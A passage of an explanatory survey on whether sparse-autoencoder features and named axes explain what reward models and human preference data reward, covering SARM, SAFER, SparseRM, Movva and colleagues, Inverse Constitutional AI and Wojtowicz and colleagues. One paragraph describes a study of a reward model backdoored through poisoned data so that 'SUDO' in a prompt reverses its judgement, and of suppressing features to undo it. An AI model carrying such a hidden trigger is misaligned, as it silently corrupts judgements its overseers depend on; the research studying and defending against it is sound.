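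Accuracy is weak evidence that the features are interpretable, though. Zhang and colleagues replaced SARM's encoder with a random layer of the same size, and the model still scored 68.4, above GPT-4o's 64.9. The trained encoder helps, but a model can score well without it. SARM's training also changes the layers below the frozen encoder, so the encoder no longer receives the embeddings it was fitted to, and features that were interpretable before this training may not be afterwards.

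### Names and the texts behind them

To name SARM's features, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on preference data it had not trained on and collected the passages that activated each feature. GPT-4o then described what the passages had in common and rated their consistency. The published examples look sensible at first. "Calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations" have positive weights in the reward, while "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice" have negative ones. This agreement between names and weights is some evidence for the names, because GPT-4o worked from the passages and the weights came from annotators' choices.

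The passages fit the names less well. One passage under "ethical considerations" is only an invitation for the user to ask more questions. "Derogatory and offensive" includes advice to live frugally and use aliases. The same sentence about reusable, modular code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Two of the three passages for "calculations and programming" end in a boxed final answer, so the feature might track finished answers.

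Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of mistake in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's embeddings of 2,000 reasoning texts it had produced during reinforcement learning, half with high rewards and half with low ones. A selected subset of features separated the two groups with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 means tight, distant clusters and 0 means no separation). These features could easily be mislabelled "good reasoning".

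But Nagilla and colleagues could separate the high-reward texts from the low-reward ones without looking inside the model. A classifier that only counted words and phrases reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out texts. Another, which used only a text's length, whether its reasoning section was closed, and whether it had a boxed answer, averaged 0.70. 99% of the high-reward texts had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The features may therefore mostly reflect whether the model finished its answer.

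The clean clusters were also partly an artefact. Across all 16,384 features, the silhouette score was only 0.005, and the 0.79 came from keeping the features that best separated these same texts. A public autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all. The study is small, with single training runs, and the figure for the three simple cues varied widely between data splits (±0.20), so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to completeness. A feature that tracks completeness would not be defective, since finished answers may well deserve higher rewards, but it would be wrong to call it "good reasoning".

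SAFER's names have a different weakness. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest |sᵢ| for relevance to safety, and Li and colleagues kept the 32 that got the top rating of 5. In a check on 100 random features, more than 80% of GPT-4o's ratings were identical to human ones, and none differed by more than two points. But the rating scale gives a 5 to "unsafe content or refusal", so GPT-4o and the human raters can agree perfectly without deciding which of the two a feature responds to.

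That distinction matters in a reward model, and some of the feature names seem to be wrong about it. Li and colleagues list feature 11702 among the unsafe ones, as "harmful or unsafe content", but GPT-4o's explanation describes texts about avoiding harm and promoting respect and consent. Their top-ranked feature, 1472, is more active in the preferred responses (its score is +0.59), but GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Perhaps it tracks the subject of discrimination, which comes up both in a racist joke and in a refusal to write one. Comparing the feature's activity in a response that helps and one that refuses, when both discuss the same harmful subject, would show whether it responds to the subject or to the refusal.

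For SparseRM, Liu and colleagues looked up the ten leading features for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They list four as directly related to judging whether a statement is correct:

- "Concluding or summarizing statements"
- "Negation or disagreement"
- "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling"
- "WRONG, untrue remarks"

The last clearly fits, but the first has little to do with truth. These names also describe when a feature is active, but SparseRM uses the projection onto the feature's direction. The directions are not perpendicular, so a projection can be large because other features are active. The small network then combines all 256 projections, so no single name explains a score.

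None of the three teams tested the fidelity of a feature's description by asking a judge to predict from it alone where new responses would fall. GPT-4o and SAFER's human raters always saw texts that had activated the feature, so they could not tell whether its name was too broad.

### Changing the features

Interventions can test what a feature does. Zhang and colleagues identified the SARM feature most closely associated with the preferred responses in safety data and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for all other responses, including the rejected ones to the same prompts.

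Multiplying the feature's weight wᵢ by a changes a response's score by exactly (a − 1)wᵢzᵢ. The experiment therefore tests fidelity, as in matrix factorization, by showing where the feature is active in new data. The result is encouraging, because a feature that tracked only the topic of safety would also have changed the scores of the rejected responses. But the experiment covers only one feature, which Zhang and colleagues chose for its link to safety data rather than for its description.

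Li and colleagues changed the training data instead. They used the 32 safety features to score how strongly each preference pair favours safe behaviour, reversed the labels of the top-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models. For comparison, they reversed the labels of random pairs, or of the pairs with the largest gap in reward. These are the RewardBench scores for the 3-billion-parameter model after reversing 5% of the labels.

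| | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random pairs reversed | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Pairs with the largest reward gap reversed | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Pairs chosen by safety features reversed | 75.1 | 90.5 |

As a group, the features clearly pick out the pairs from which the model learns about safety. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores also raised the safety result slightly, from 94.9 to 96.5. But the experiment lacks two obvious comparisons. One is with a simple search for refusals, which might find the same pairs. The other is with the features that have the largest |sᵢ|, chosen without GPT-4o's ratings. Since all the data were about safety, these features might have worked just as well, in which case the experiment would be no evidence that their names are accurate.

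Researchers can also find and suppress harmful features without naming them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that reverse their preference after a change that preserves meaning. In one experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased both responses, focusing on the words that most affected the score, until the preference flipped. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. They also used an existing reward model with a backdoor, trained on poisoned data so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its judgement.

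They then ranked sparse features by how much each one's activity rose after the change, and suppressed the features with the largest increases. The table gives results only for the harmlessness pairs that the reward model originally ranked correctly.

| Reward model and change | Correct preference restored | Unaltered pairs still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrase | 29.5% | 85.8% |
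| Llama-3.1-8B, added phrases | 25.2% | 83.9% |
| Poisoned 7B model, backdoor | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The backdoor depends on features that can be suppressed with almost no side effects. Paraphrasing seems to work through many features that also help the model judge ordinary pairs. Suppressing these can severely reduce accuracy, and it lowered the RewardBench 2 score of a reward model based on Qwen3-4B from 83.0 to 59.6. Part of this drop may come from the autoencoder, because the method replaces the model's embedding with the autoencoder's approximate reconstruction before suppressing any features.

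A learned correction, which adds a weighted sum of all the features to the reward, worked better on the added phrases. It restored 81.3% of preferences in the Llama model and kept 96.1% of unaltered pairs correct. It restored only 20.5% on paraphrases.

### Features that miss cases or fail to return

Even a well-named feature may be inactive on text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often this happens in a public autoencoder with about a million features, built for the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each sampled feature, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 text excerpts that activated it and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Because the new texts are generated directly from examples, a poor description of the feature doesn't lower its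 measured sensitivity.

Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, most were active on more than half of the newly generated texts, but 82 were not, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer. The generated texts did not cause the failures. Human judges who did not know where each text came from found 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that activated it.

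About 6% of the readable features miss at least half of the cases they seem to cover. The true share may be higher, since Tian and colleagues had to leave out nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled, including rare ones. One known cause is that a specific feature can take over from a general one. For example, a "maths" feature can stay inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature is active. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. A response may still contain harmful advice when the "harmful actions and advice" feature contributes nothing to its SARM-style score.

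A feature may also fail to reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million token embeddings with reference versions trained on 500 million. Each feature has one direction in the encoder, which determines when it is active, and another in the decoder. The researchers matched each autoencoder's features one to one with those of its reference version, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature matches loosely if both matchings pair it with the same reference feature, and strictly if both cosines also exceed 0.7.

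| Training data | ReLU, loose | ReLU, strict | BatchTopK, loose | BatchTopK, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

These results are for two common types of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B. When trained on 25 or 50 million embeddings, the autoencoders reconstructed the language model's embeddings almost as well as the reference versions did, so good reconstruction does not mean that an autoencoder has found the same features. Loosely matched features can also have quite different descriptions. In one pair, one description mentioned cancer, diseases and medical research, while the other mentioned mathematical expressions and code.

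Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, but their comparison does not show how closely two reference versions would match each other. They cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts also learned substantially different features. In the method's defence, they note that Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, so the most important features may be the ones that reappear after retraining. SARM's autoencoder was trained on about 50 million embeddings, one per text sequence, which is in the range where many features failed the strict test. Neither SARM nor SAFER checks whether its published features reappear after retraining.

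### Detection and discovery

A linear probe, the usual alternative for detecting a known concept, is a simple classifier trained on labelled embeddings without an autoencoder. Liu and colleagues tested a close equivalent by giving SparseRM's small network different inputs from Gemma-2-9B and measuring the percentage of preference pairs it ranked correctly with each.

| Input | General safety | Hostile prompts | TruthfulQA |
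|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| 256 selected feature directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activity of selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Choosing the directions with an autoencoder adds one to three points over random directions and gives no advantage over the full embedding. Using the features' activity, which is what their names describe, performs even worse. Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalise better. When they used each reward model to filter a language model's training data, the sparse version led to slightly better results, such as 79.9 compared with 78.7 on general safety. With 1,000 test pairs, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

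*Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports the opposite result. On harmlessness data paraphrased by GPT-4o, a classifier that had to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones scored 94.6% with sparse features and 50.9% with ordinary embeddings from the Llama reward model. The gap may be this large partly because of how the features were averaged. Both representations were averaged over all the words in a response, but the autoencoder first set weak features to zero at each word, so a few unusual words could still stand out. Applying a probe to the ordinary embeddings at each word before averaging might close much of the gap. The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, because the altered pairs were compared with unaltered pairs and not with paraphrases that left the preference intact.

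Peng and colleagues argue in their position paper that such comparisons overlook the method's main purpose. If researchers already know which concept they want, they can label examples and train a probe. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when they don't know what to look for, because it produces candidate concepts that nobody had to think of beforehand.

This argument makes sense of much of the evidence. A feature that misses half its cases or disappears on retraining can still help uncover hidden reasons, provided that someone tests the concept it suggests by other means, but either flaw makes it unsuitable for monitoring harmful advice. SARM, SAFER and SparseRM name features without running such tests. Movva and colleagues do test their descriptions on new pairs, but their features come from preference datasets rather than from inside a reward model.

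## Finding named features in preference datasets

Another way to learn what a reward model rewards is to study the human choices it is trained on. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, without starting from a list of hypotheses. Their method finds ways in which responses differ, names them, and then checks whether people favoured them.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and discuss five in detail. LMArena contains the public's votes between chatbots, HH-RLHF compares responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Reddit data rank comments by upvotes. For PRISM and Community Alignment, people from several countries talked to chatbots about values. The researchers removed questions with an objectively correct answer because a text embedding is unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

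### From response pairs to named features

The method takes two responses in random order. An embedding model turns each into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the method subtracts one list from the other. It leaves out the prompt, which hardly improved predictions on most datasets.

A sparse autoencoder, trained separately for each dataset, then represents these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. The dictionaries used inside reward models are far larger, but two answers to the same prompt differ in only a few ways. Movva and colleagues dropped the step that sets negative values to zero, so the sign of a feature shows which response has more of it. Up to this point, the method has not used the annotators' choices.

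GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is very active and describing what separates the two responses. It does this five times with different examples, and the description with the highest fidelity, as judged by GPT-5-mini, is selected. That description is kept if its correlation with the feature is statistically significant after a correction for testing many features. This test is lenient, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs and 32 features.

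The last step brings in the choices, with one logistic regression per feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Without ℓ, β would include the effect of length for any feature that is more common in longer answers. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate. For example, −34% means that, at equal length, a response with more of the feature wins about 33% of the time and the other response wins about 67%.

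### Which preferences the responses can reveal

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the preferences measurable in the two datasets have little in common. In PRISM, responses differ mostly in whether and how the chatbot engages. Some answer only "yes", some decline to give an opinion, and some contain nothing substantive about Israel and Palestine. In Community Alignment, responses differ in content, such as whether they emphasize sustainability, luxury, tradition or community ties.

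The likely reason is how the two teams produced the responses. PRISM's team drew them independently from 21 language models. For Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values.

They had first surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using hand-picked responses that leaned secular or traditional, or towards self-expression or economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country. But state-of-the-art language models given the same prompts in English produced answers that nearly all leaned secular and towards self-expression. A set of four independent answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Asking the models for diverse values raised these figures to 60% and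 53%. PRISM's annotators therefore rarely had a traditional response to choose, so the absence of a secular-traditional feature in PRISM is no evidence that they were indifferent to religion or tradition.

PRISM's design also makes its expressed preferences harder to interpret. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of the data and looked for what predicts whether it ranks a pair correctly. One of the strongest predictors was which language model had written the responses. One of PRISM's features is "avoids the phrase 'As an AI'", with a win rate of +5%. If annotators liked certain models for their accuracy, the regression would also give a positive weight to any verbal habit those models had.

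Verhoeven and colleagues built their own sparse autoencoder the same way, again with 32 features and about four active. Reward models rank some pairs in PRISM correctly without having seen them and others only after training on them, and the features clearly separated these two groups. People chose long, neutral, compliant answers in the first group and very short ones in the second. The features separated the groups much less well in Community Alignment, probably because one model wrote all the responses and the differences between them are subtler.

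### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested how much of people's choices the features capture by predicting the choices from all 32 features together. They compared these predictions with those from the full embedding difference and from a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The table gives the AUC for each, where 0.5 is chance.

| | 32 features | Full embedding difference | Fine-tuned reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
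|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The features also keep, on average, 84% of the embedding's gain over guessing, so reducing 1,536 numbers to about four active ones loses fairly little. More is lost earlier, when the embedding model turns the text into numbers. HH-RLHF is the worst case, and the prompt does matter there. Letting prompt and response interact raised the embedding's AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, but most of the gap to the reward model remains unexplained.

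Unlike these figures, the fidelity test measures how well the names fit, and its average correlation was 0.33. Even a perfect judge could not reach 1, because it records only which response has more of a quality, not how much more. Still, 0.33 is low, and Movva and colleagues treat a description as a starting point for reading examples. Other ways of choosing axes did worse. When they named the 32 leading principal components by the same procedure, the average correlation was 0.13, and fewer than five descriptions per dataset passed, compared with about 20 for the sparse features. Even raw embedding dimensions, picked for their high variance, were easier to name than principal components.

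Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tried the method on another dataset and got an average fidelity of 0.21. The method predicted 60.4% of choices, against 83.5% for an ordinary reward model. The test was harsh because the data include mathematics problems of the kind that Movva and colleagues filter out. Wang, Mu and colleagues also built a reward model with 20 heads and a router that weights them for each prompt, and it reached a fidelity of 0.38. But the descriptions of its heads, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", identify the prompts a head handles rather than the qualities it rewards.

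Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and the method never uses these explanations. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of them with the four most active features of each pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features, so many of the feature descriptions are broad enough to match by accident. The comparison also ignores direction, so an annotator who praised a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The result is good evidence that the features describe things annotators notice, but weaker evidence that they have the right effect on the choice.

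Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 of the features that predict choices. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The raters judged whether the phrase describing each feature was clear, not whether it fitted the data.

Features with similar names can have win rates of opposite sign. In PRISM, a feature called "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" has a win rate of +5%, while one called "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" has a win rate of −8%. In Reddit, the win rate is +29% for long, detailed explanations or anecdotes and −10% for detailed explanations in several sentences. Each regression contains only one feature and length, so the opposite signs can't come from putting both features in the same regression. The features in each pair must differ in some way that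 their names leave out, and a reader couldn't tell from the names alone which one people like.

The evidence that features reappear after retraining is also weak. Movva and colleagues retrained the autoencoder on HH-RLHF once from a different random start and once with a different embedding model. They then matched each original feature to the one in the new run with the most similar description. This method finds a match for every feature, even when the two sets are very different. They show five pairs for each comparison but don't report how often features reappeared overall. In most of these pairs the two features look alike, but one pair matches questioning the user's motives with expressing confusion.

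Increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct, well-described ones in Community Alignment from 24 to 72, but did not improve predictions across the datasets. The figure of 32 is therefore not a finding about how many concerns people have.

### The same quality liked in one dataset and disliked in another

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so two features called "humour" in different datasets are different directions. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues used a dozen general descriptions instead of the features. For 10,000 pairs per dataset, they had GPT-5-mini mark which response fitted each description better. This also tests the names more fairly than the AUC does, because it predicts the choices from the descriptions alone.

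Many features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, but in PRISM it had a negative effect, the largest effect of any description. A critical stance that stresses harms helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment.

Reddit users favoured humour and PRISM's annotators disfavoured it, but the datasets differ in who chose, what they had asked, and whether a person or a chatbot had written the joke. The comparison can't separate these causes, so the claim that people prefer humour can only be judged true or false for a specific dataset. Developers often pool several datasets to train one reward model, and the opposite preferences could cancel out in such a mixture, as they did for the two camps of annotators in the earlier humour example.

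### Why sustainability lost

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability and eco-friendly options had a win rate of −34%, one of the largest effects in the dataset. Movva and colleagues doubt that this is because the annotators don't care about the environment, since 75% of the annotators place themselves at the centre or on the left.

The examples suggest a more mundane explanation, which is that annotators seem to have rejected responses for raising issues the user hadn't asked about. In one example, the user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommends renting or buying second-hand. In another, the user asks how a beginner can build a website, and the losing response starts with the environmental impact of web hosting. The data collection probably caused this, because a model told to write four responses with diverse values will make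 some of them promote a cause, whatever the prompt.

The rest of the feature list supports the same conclusion. Responses did better when they left out community ties (+20%), technological solutions (+19%) or a financial framing (+14%), and worse when they dwelt on luxury (−10%) or on mindfulness and relaxation (−10%). Few people could object to all of these topics on principle. Responses did best (+36%) when they gave practical suggestions and didn't turn the question into an ethical or philosophical one.

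Irrelevance may not fully explain the sustainability effect. The size of the effect varied with annotators' politics and country, so their attitudes probably contribute. In a third example, about why remote work is growing, lower emissions from commuting are a possible answer. Sorting the prompts by whether sustainability is relevant and estimating the effect separately in each group would settle the question, but Movva and colleagues did not do this.

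Their method could hardly have found the better name by itself, because it embeds only the responses. A feature can capture that a response mentions sustainability, but not that the prompt gave no reason to mention it. Wang and colleagues object to a related weakness, which is that sparse features usually have one fixed weight for all prompts. A reward model trained on these data could make the same mistake and give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability, even when people ask how to cut their emissions. The name describes the text correctly and the −34% is a real regularity in the choices, but we can't infer from them what people value.

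### Asking a language model for the reasons

A more direct approach is to show a language model the choices and ask it to explain them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for a short "constitution", a list of plain-language principles from which a language model can reconstruct the annotators' choices. A model reads each pair of responses, along with which one was chosen, and proposes principles such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The principles with the highest number of correct votes minus incorrect votes form the constitution.

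The most telling test used human choices from the AlpacaEval benchmark with every label reversed. On pairs not used to write the principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels on its own and 66% when given a constitution. The constitution must therefore contain information about the data. With the original labels, the constitution did not improve agreement, because GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and that none of them necessarily gives people's actual reasons.

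Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features or principles per dataset from each. Of their 50 features, 43 predicted choices at a statistically significant level, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. In a regression that included both sets, 34 features and 21 principles were significant, although the principles did better on one safety dataset. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce general principles about clarity or directness. It missed the penalty for sustainability and, on LMArena, the preference for headings and bullet points. The comparison may favour the sparse features, because a language model had to score the principles from their wording, while the features apparently had exact values from the autoencoder. Both methods contributed significant predictors to the joint regression, so using them together makes sense.

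Scoring from wording is less reliable than it sounds. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis, 2026) kept the principles fixed and varied the method for turning them into decisions. A language model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote of the principles on only 73% of pairs. When different models considered the same principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when one model repeated the task. The fidelity scores for sparse features might well have differed with another judge too, since GPT-5 wrote the feature descriptions and a smaller model from the same family checked them.

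As with the student who picked Brown University, a choice alone does not reveal the reason for it, and a plausible-sounding guess can be wrong. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wrote a sentence containing two nonsense words. Both chatbot responses politely asked what the user meant, and the annotator chose the longer one, which named the puzzling words. Most people, and most language models, would infer a preference for detail. But the annotator wrote that the shorter response had asked the user to rephrase "in English", which came across as snarky and dismissive.

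Bell and colleagues therefore built a constitution from annotators' written reasons and general statements of what people want from AI. Survey participants clearly preferred it to one from Inverse Constitutional AI. It is unclear how much the reasons contributed to this preference, because the general statements brought in concerns such as privacy and safety that rarely come up in everyday comparisons.

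## Building axes from the reasons people could give

The annotator who found a chatbot's request to rephrase "in English" dismissive had a reason that nobody could have inferred from the choice alone. This problem arises whenever two options differ in many ways at once. A linear preference model on an embedding of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights. If a person makes 20 choices and the 20 embedding differences are linearly independent, some set of weights reproduces all 20 choices, and this would be true even if the person had chosen by coin toss.

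A model can attribute choices to the wrong difference between options and still predict held-out choices well, as long as the right and wrong differences keep occurring together. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) calls this reward misidentification. It becomes a problem when a system maximises the learned reward, because the system then produces situations in which the two differences no longer occur together. Length and formatting are familiar examples of wrong differences, but *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that the problem goes beyond them.

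Wojtowicz and colleagues noticed that language models give sensible answers when asked why somebody might choose one option over another. Their method therefore collects reasons first and then looks for matching directions in the embedding space, whereas Movva and colleagues find features first and name them afterwards.

### From reasons to directions

The method has five stages, shown here for a collection of 100 films.

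1. The program draws 100 pairs of films, some with similar embeddings and some with very different ones.
2. For each pair, the language model Qwen3-32B writes five reasons to prefer one film and five to prefer the other. The reasons must be general tastes that don't mention either film, such as "Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension".
3. The same model merges the 1,000 reasons into themes and condenses these into a short list of dimensions. Each dimension describes more or less of a single quality, so humour and horror become two dimensions and not the two ends of one.
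4. For each dimension, the model compares pairs of films and picks the one with more of the quality, or calls the difference negligible. It makes about 30 comparisons per film, each in both orders, and the program discards inconsistent answers. A Bradley-Terry model turns the rest into a score sₖ for every film.
5. Ridge regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best matches the scores.

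The last step solves

vₖ = argmin over v of Σ (sₖ(a) − v·φ(a))² + αₖ‖v‖²

where the sum runs over all films a. The first term is small when a film's position along v matches its score. Without the penalty αₖ, infinitely many directions would match the scores exactly, because the embedding has far more numbers than there are films. The program then scales vₖ to length one.

One of the ten film dimensions is emotional depth.

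| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Emotionally Neutral | Highly Emotional |
| Description | Characters barely develop, and the film asks for little emotional involvement | Characters develop fully, and the film is moving |
| Typical viewer | Puts plot before character arcs | Wants transformative storytelling |
| Example | *Meet the Spartans* | *The Color Purple* |

The description is easy to understand, but it combines emotional impact with well-developed characters, and a work can have either without the other. A tearjerker, for example, can have thin characters.

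Like outside labels, the scores anchor the axes, so they can no longer be freely rotated. But the scores depend on one language model, which wrote the reasons, condensed them and scored the films. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the axes may inherit the model's biases, and they did not check their lists against an outside taxonomy.

Even with the scores fixed, the direction depends on the fitting method. As a check, the researchers also computed each direction as a concept vector from the highest- and lowest-scoring options. The cosines between the two versions ranged from 0.56 to 0.70 for films and from 0.72 to 0.83 for moral dilemmas. A cosine of 0.6 is an angle of 53 degrees, which is far closer than chance in 4,096 dimensions, but the two versions could still order new films quite differently. The researchers don't report how well either version predicts the scores of films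 left out of the fit, which would be the most direct test of fidelity.

### How much the named axes cover

Wojtowicz and colleagues built axes for four collections: 300 actions in moral dilemmas, 100 films, 100 wines and 50 responses from language models. They measured how much of the variance in embedding differences each set of axes covers, and compared it with the variance covered by the same number of leading principal components, which is the maximum possible for that number of axes.

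| | Named axes | Variance covered | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% |

Axes with low coverage can still predict choices well, because the variance describes how the options differ, not what people care about. The film embeddings come from short texts that give the title, genres, director, main cast and plot, so much of the variance may reflect names and settings. Suppose humour accounts for 2% of the variance and a viewer cares about nothing else. Her weights then lie along the humour axis, so that axis alone predicts her choices as well as her true weights on the full embedding would. With only 20 choices to learn from, a model fitted to the humour axis would probably predict better than one fitted to the full embedding, which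 could wrongly give weight to the other 98% of the variance.

The same restriction is a problem when the list omits a reason. For example, none of the ten film axes covers a favourite actor or whether the viewer has already seen the film.

The figure for language-model responses is hard to interpret because the measure compares two responses drawn at random from the collection. If they answer different prompts, much of the variance comes from the topic, which largely cancels out when people compare two answers to the same prompt. The named axes also overlap more for this collection. For example, the list includes both "practicality" and "actionability", and both "conciseness" and "efficiency". On average, the other axes leave 54% of an axis's variation unexplained, compared with 84% to 90% in the other three collections.

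### Predicting choices with the named axes

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the dilemma and film axes in two preregistered experiments, fixing their hypotheses and analyses before they collected the data. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people picked the film they would rather watch right now. Each person made 20 choices, and the model predicted each choice from weights fitted to the other 19.

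About a third of the participants only made choices. For them, accuracy was 8.1 percentage points higher with the named axes than with ten random axes on dilemmas, and 6.8 points higher on films.

Random axes are a weak baseline, since ten of them cover on average only 10/4,096 of the variance, or 0.24%. Principal components are a much better one. They cover roughly twice as much variance as the named axes, yet the named axes predicted dilemma choices better and film choices about equally well. Using readable axes therefore did not reduce accuracy relative to principal components. The researchers show this comparison only in a graph, without a significance test, and they don't include a model fitted to the full embedding.

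The design may also have favored the named axes, because all participants began with five practice trials that each introduced one dimension and asked which option had more of it. People who have just learned to spot emotional depth, for example, may choose by it more than they otherwise would.

Twenty choices are very few to learn from, even if the named qualities are the right ones. The researchers simulated people who cared about only two or three of those qualities and chose with some random noise. From the choices alone, the named axes predicted about 59% of the simulated people's choices on dilemmas and 65% on films.

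### When people prefer a description that predicts no better

The other participants could correct the model. After each choice, they saw inferences about three of the axes on which the options differed most, such as "You value Tradition Adherence". One group could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change its level, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

The program averages these answers into a second set of weights m, rescales it, and fits the person's weights w by minimising

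−Σₜ log σ(w·uₜ) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − m‖²

For choice t, uₜ is the chosen option's position on the ten axes minus the rejected option's. A larger μ pulls the weights closer to what the person reported, and when μ = 0 the report has no effect.

At the end, participants compared two summaries of their preferences, one from the model with their edits and one from the same axes without the edits. They also rated one prediction from each model. The table shows the edited model's advantage, with accuracy in percentage points and ratings on six-point scales. The researchers tuned the settings for the first column on other participants after the experiment. The second column uses the settings that produced the summaries participants saw.

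| | Accuracy, tuned settings | Accuracy, original settings | Preference for summary | Rating of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, change level | +2.3 | +1.1 (n.s.) | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 (n.s.) | +0.1 (n.s.) | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, change level | +2.6 | +0.5 (n.s.) | +1.37 | +0.52 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

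People who kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the edited summary, although the edits did not improve accuracy. The reported effect size implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +1 points for the change in accuracy. A gain like the 4.5 points on dilemmas is therefore very unlikely, and a lack of data is not the main explanation for the result.

The gap is wider at the original settings, which are the right ones to compare with the ratings. At those settings, neither kind of edit detectably improved accuracy on films, yet people liked the edited film summaries about twice as much as the edited dilemma summaries.

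The procedure itself partly explains the preference for the edited summary. Someone who has repeatedly removed "You love Action Intensity" will probably prefer a summary that leaves it out. The edited summary may also be more accurate. A person can love historical films in general and still want a comedy tonight, so their edits can describe them well without predicting these 20 choices.

The prediction ratings come closer to a test of accuracy, because participants judged the model's pick for a new pair of options. But they rated only one pair per model, which the program selected mainly because the two models disagreed about it. The rating would have been a real test if participants had made their own choice before seeing the model's pick.

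Endorsement is therefore evidence that a description matches how people see their own tastes. But people can easily endorse a description even if the axis behind it doesn't predict what they choose, so researchers have to test its predictions separately.

### How well people know their own reasons

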